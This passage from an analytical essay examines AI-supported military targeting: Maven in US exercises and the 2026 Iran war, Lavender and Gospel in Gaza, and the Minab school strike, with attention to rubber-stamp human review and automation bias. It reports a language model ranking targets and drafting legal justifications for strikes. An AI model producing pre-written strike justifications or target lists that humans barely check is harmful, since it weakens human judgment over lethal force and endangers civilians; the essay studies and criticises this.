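*Machine Failing* (2024) uses both cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually fixes its requirements first and leaves most testing until the design is nearly finished, when problems between crew and machine are hardest to correct. Neither Fitts lists nor the joint cognitive systems approach can help designers much if they first see a crew use the system at that stage.

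### Missing cases and hindsight

This evidence comes from very few events. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, examines four cases: the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Investigators also select engagements that killed the wrong people, and nobody has published a count of the false alarms that crews recognized in time.

Without a count of the system's false reports of attack, nobody can say how good the crews were. If the system made four such reports in 2003 and crews stopped two of the engagements, they caught half of its errors. If it made two hundred and they stopped all but two, they caught 99 percent, and removing them would have allowed 198 more mistaken engagements. The 41,000 sorties don't settle this, because that figure doesn't show how many aircraft the software mistook for missiles.

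Hindsight distorts the remaining cases. Woods and colleagues warn that knowing how an event ended changes how people judge the decisions before it. Hawley made the same complaint about the proposed reprimand. Woods and colleagues also observe that accidents usually require several failures at once, so an investigator who favors either frame can find a cause that fits it. The Tornado inquiry, for example, identified both broad criteria and an isolated crew.

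Tests could provide the missing figures, since testers know which aircraft are friendly. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script, but he doesn't say how often.

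## Field evidence from AI-supported targeting

Like the Patriot tests, reports from recent wars describe mistakes but not how many of them the staff caught. They do show how armed forces divide the work when software proposes targets and people approve them. The quality of this evidence varies. Official statements set out the rules a force says it follows, and outsiders usually can't check whether it did. Independent studies are better evidence of practice, but few researchers have seen the software up close. Critics can challenge people who give interviews under their own names, though many of them built the systems, sell them or used to run them. Anonymous testimony often comes from those closest to the work, but readers can't judge the witnesses' motives.

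### Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, an independent study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. The study is the best public source on who did what, but it focuses on how the Army developed the software and leaves out operational details because the Army still uses the system.

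In the exercises, the software collected data from satellites and other sensors and used image recognition to highlight images for analysts to review. Officers then chose targets. The software sent each request up the chain of command and on to a firing unit, and later stored the analysts' damage assessments. In a 2024 speech, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the Corps' deputy commander, described the original exercise as identifying potential targets and passing them digitally to "a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024).

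A Fitts list would suggest much the same division, since the machine searches, stores and transmits while people judge. But the Corps drew more on joint design to arrive at it. Engineers worked beside the soldiers, developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, and regular exercises tested the results, so procedures and programs changed together. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. The arrangement depended on people taking on a new task, deciding which algorithms to trust.

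According to Probasco, the Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The Corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the earlier one drew on more than 2,000. It isn't clear which measure of performance the comparison uses, and the Corps was firing at practice targets rather than fighting a war. The 20 also don't include the engineers at the exercises or the staff of at least 21 software companies, who may have taken over some of the work. Even if 200 of them were counted, the Corps would have used about a ninth of the staff.

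Army leaders wanted to use the improvement to go faster. They hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That would allow 72 seconds for each decision if all twenty people decided, but only 14 if four of them had the authority. The law of stretched systems predicts a goal like this, although setting it doesn't show that anyone has reached it. Soldiers noticed the weather problem because they could see that the labels were getting worse. They would be less likely to notice with 14 seconds for each decision.

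Insiders have mixed views of the result. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a practitioners' account, credits Maven's detection tool and related technologies with cutting a target's lifecycle from days to minutes. Cogbill gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Neither assessment shows how many targets were wrong, so people outside the Corps cannot tell whether a better classifier or a larger cell would have improved the list. The DASH trials had the same weakness, because their organizers reported speed more fully than quality.

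### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army used Fire Factory, a program for planning air strikes, in Gaza in 2021, according to IEMed (2025). Two other programs became central to the debate about the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel proposes places to attack, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Lavender, as journalists describe it, scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

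*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, revealed the program of that name through testimony from six anonymous intelligence officers. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous, for *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Both accounts rest largely on anonymous testimony, though Dwoskin also used documents and named sources.

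Her sources say that before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day, 730 times the earlier rate. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock early in the war, and many checked the programs' recommendations, which could take from three minutes to five hours each. The number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction fell from two to one. One soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

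The officers Abraham quotes described even quicker checks. In the extract Longreads (2024) published, one said he usually gave each target about "20 seconds", enough to make sure it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The reported times don't necessarily conflict, since they may come from different units, months or stages of the work. According to Utrecht University's summary of the testimony, the number of people marked peaked at 37,000.

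The IDF, as the Israeli army is known, rejected much of this in an official reply to the Guardian.

| Question | Testimony to journalists | Army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that predicts who is a militant | "Simply a database" that cross-references intelligence, and the army uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| What did people check? | Sometimes only that the target was male | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently |
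| How did officers judge civilian harm? | By fixed allowances, such as up to 20 civilians for a junior militant | By an individual assessment for each target |

The two accounts in the first row contradict each other about what the software does. On checks, the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true if the officers ignored the directives or received other orders. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman also defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023 the army had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article quoted in the AI Incident Database.

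If the officers are right, a person still approved the attacks, but in some cases that person only confirmed the target's sex instead of verifying the target. A shortage of reviewers probably doesn't explain this. If 100 of the 300 soldiers had checked Lavender's names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 and finished in about 46 days. Commanders wanted targets sooner. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said "they were always pressuring us" to provide more. More reviewers would have helped only if commanders had also required them to spend longer on each name.

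Ynetnews also reports the sources' claim that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a random sample and finding it 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were not militants, and confirming that a target was male would have removed only the women among them. If an independent human source confirmed every real militant and wrongly confirmed one in five of the others, requiring one such source would leave 740 wrong names, and requiring two would leave 148. Without corroboration, the software would have to be 98 percent accurate to leave only 740. These confirmation rates are invented, and two sources may repeat the same mistaken rumour, but the example shows how much a change in the approval rule can matter compared with an improvement in the software.

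Commanders decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill in each strike, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed that number. In +972 Magazine's podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says the army mostly attacked suspected militants in their homes because they were easier to find there, and used another program to learn when they had returned.

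Software also helped estimate civilian harm. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings by dividing the number of people in a district, estimated from mobile phones, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the light turned green and the case could go to a commander. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 200 phones are connected there. The result is 20 percent, so the light is green. If another 150 people are there but are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true figure is 35 percent. The soldier thought telephoning residents would have been slower but more accurate. US doctrine forbids deciding such a question by a numeric process alone. Here a commander still decided, but the percentage determined which buildings reached the commander.

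One of the problems would have been easy to fix. Former officials said that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Labeling each finding would have let a commander ask for corroboration, without a better algorithm or more analysts. Bradshaw and colleagues call for this kind of observability.

### The 2026 war with Iran

C4ISRNET reports that General Michael Kurilla, who had championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, took elements of it with him to US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The command relied heavily on Maven after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000, while the Trump administration's figure at about that time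 was 11,000.

Press accounts give the software a larger role than Probasco's study does. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven classifying targets, recommending weapons and generating strike plans. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by strategic importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven presents a commander with options, and a language model lets people ask Maven questions in ordinary English. The Pentagon planned to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want its model used for fully automated strikes.

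A lawyer who starts with a draft justification instead of the facts has to look for what the draft omits, because it is already written to support the strike. Nobody has published how often lawyers changed or rejected these drafts, or how long they spent on them.

In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the vendor Palantir, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. That would make each person 1,300 to 2,600 times as productive. Someone working twelve hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each target. That isn't enough time to study a site, so the claim probably leaves out the people who collected the intelligence and validated the targets over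 many years.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many possible high-value targets as they can. The systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have confused the two. This is one expert's opinion, but it identifies a human task that more targets don't make easier. Someone still has to connect each target with the commander's aims, the first phase of the targeting cycle.

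### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That article, a Bloomberg investigation, relies on unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, who blamed a series of smaller failures. Other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, including Free Press Journal in *Minab School Strike*, Zee News in *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and Ukraine's Focus in *Провал розвідки і технологій*. These reports don't independently confirm the account, because they all rely on the same officials.

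| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed | The note went into a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| Staff reviewed the site in later years | The database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Targeting officials looked at satellite images | They relied on images about seven years old that didn't show the school |
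| Maven combined more than 150 sources of data | Some staff expected it to catch old or conflicting intelligence, and it didn't |
| Specialists in protecting civilians could have checked the site | Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of them reviewed it |

Commercial satellite images showed a wall around the school by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018, so an image from about 2019 should have shown them too. Either the image's reported age is wrong or somebody missed the wall and the pitch.

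The accounts differ about the software's part. Former officers told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the site was probably on a list that people had built up over decades. People would normally have reviewed such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would have requested computer analysis of the images only if they saw something odd. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. This second-hand report is weak evidence, but it is compatible with the officers' account, since Maven could have recommended the site because it was on the old list. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. Both the company and the officials have reason to place the blame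 elsewhere.

If the officials are right, the staff showed a form of automation bias. They took the absence of a warning as a sign that Maven had checked the data, but nobody had assigned that check to Maven. Neither the staff nor the software compared each entry with recent evidence.

Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Raising that figure would not have helped, because the missiles were aimed at coordinates already on file, and a better classifier would not have corrected the database. Albergotti argues that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike. Software that compared the database's thousands of entries with new images might have helped, and a Fitts list assigns that sort of repetitive work to machines. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that rechecks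 the intelligence behind a target.

More reviewers might also have prevented it, depending on what they could see. If checking a site takes twenty minutes, one person would need about 42 eight-hour days to check 1,000 sites, and ten people would need about four. But if all ten looked at the same old image, they would probably have approved the school too. The surest remedy was to connect the analyst's note to the targeting database, which would have helped both people and software. Minab therefore gives some support to both frames, since a Fitts list identifies a job that machines should have had, and the joint cognitive systems school explains why nobody noticed that it wasn't being done.

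One strike can't show whether Maven makes a campaign more or less accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined Maven's early use in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. He found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and saw no evidence that it had reduced harm. His companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), uses the same finding against advocates' claims that AI makes targeting more accurate. This independent study is useful evidence against those claims, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because more strikes or looser approval rules could have had the same effect.

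### Bode's account of distributed agency

The failures at Minab were spread over several offices and at least seven years, which makes it hard to identify when somebody decided to attack a school. Ingvild Bode's concept of distributed agency offers a way to describe such cases. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency arises from their interaction, so it can't be found by studying the person or the machine alone. Distributed agency varies along a spectrum, with more room for human choice at one end and more for the machine's output at the other. It also exists in many places at once, because many people work with many connected systems.

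Bode criticizes armed forces for planning with MABA-MABA lists, and cites a 2018 British defence ministry paper that assigns tasks by what each party does best. She also warns that a person added at the end of a process may be ornamental. Her own analysis nevertheless uses a list of differences, in which people can use common sense and judge by context, whereas machines tend to focus on details and can't answer "I don't know". She treats the list as a starting point, much as Fitts's group did.

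Maven provides the best support for her account. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switched off algorithms they no longer trusted, while some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to find faults in the intelligence on its own. If both reports are accurate, people used versions of the same product in ways that belong at different points on her spectrum. Classifying the software alone, for example by its level of automation, would not show this difference. The comparison is imperfect because developers changed Maven between 2023 and 2026 and the evidence for the two cases differs in quality.

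Gaza fits the spectrum less well. According to the officers, analysts lost most of their say over who became a target, which would move the practice toward the machine end. But commanders chose the score at which someone became a target, relaxed the rule on corroboration and set the allowances for civilian deaths. They gained power over tens of thousands of cases at once. A scale that runs from human to machine can't show agency moving from junior people to senior ones. Bode recognizes that people shape these systems at every stage, from design to use, so she could add a second dimension to show which people hold the power.

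The separate databases behind the Minab strike also show that agency can be distributed without AI. An analyst knew something that the planners didn't, which could have happened in 1970. Maven reportedly added the belief that somebody or something had already compared the records. Bode's account usefully draws attention to such beliefs, but almost any joint work would count as distributed agency, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute it. Her practical advice is more useful. She recommends mapping where people and machines interact, then judging where a shift towards the machine is acceptable. She thinks the shift may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. At Minab, a map that also showed where the two databases failed to connect might have revealed the missing check.

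Distributing agency doesn't settle who is accountable for the result. Bode notes that the law still requires human addressees, and she borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a process they had little control over. The final approver at Minab could end up in that position, and so could the analyst who wrote the 2019 note, although that person did more than most to prevent the strike.

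### Missing figures and selective reports

None of these accounts gives the number of proposals that people rejected, and a low number would be hard to interpret. If reviewers rejected only one in a hundred of Lavender's names, either the software was very accurate or the reviewers were barely checking them. To tell which, an investigator would also need to know who the people on the list were, and in Gaza perhaps nobody can establish that for all of them.

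The people who hold the records have reasons not to release them. In May, Central Command's commander promised Congress transparency about Minab. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Israeli soldiers commit a crime if they describe military technology without permission. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an independent analyst's assessment, finds that the evidence points to gains in speed more than in accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems.

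The public evidence is selective. Kohavi and Sankar chose figures about output. Abraham says in the podcast that his investigations concentrate on exposing war crimes, and that for testimony without documents he wants at least three sources and often four or five. That makes invention less likely, but it doesn't make his sources typical, because an analyst who spent an hour on each name and rejected half of them would have had little to expose. Leaked records have limits too. According to Fortune (2025), the Associated Press found in internal company data that the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as before the October 2023 attack. This measures how much the army used the models, but not what people did with the answers.

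Outsiders also discover some failures more easily than others. A missile that hits a school leaves witnesses, names and photographs, while one that hits an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot may never appear in any count. To settle the question, a military could have a separate team re-examine a random sample of its strikes and rejected proposals, using evidence the original reviewers didn't have. It could then publish how often the software, the reviewers and the two together had been wrong.
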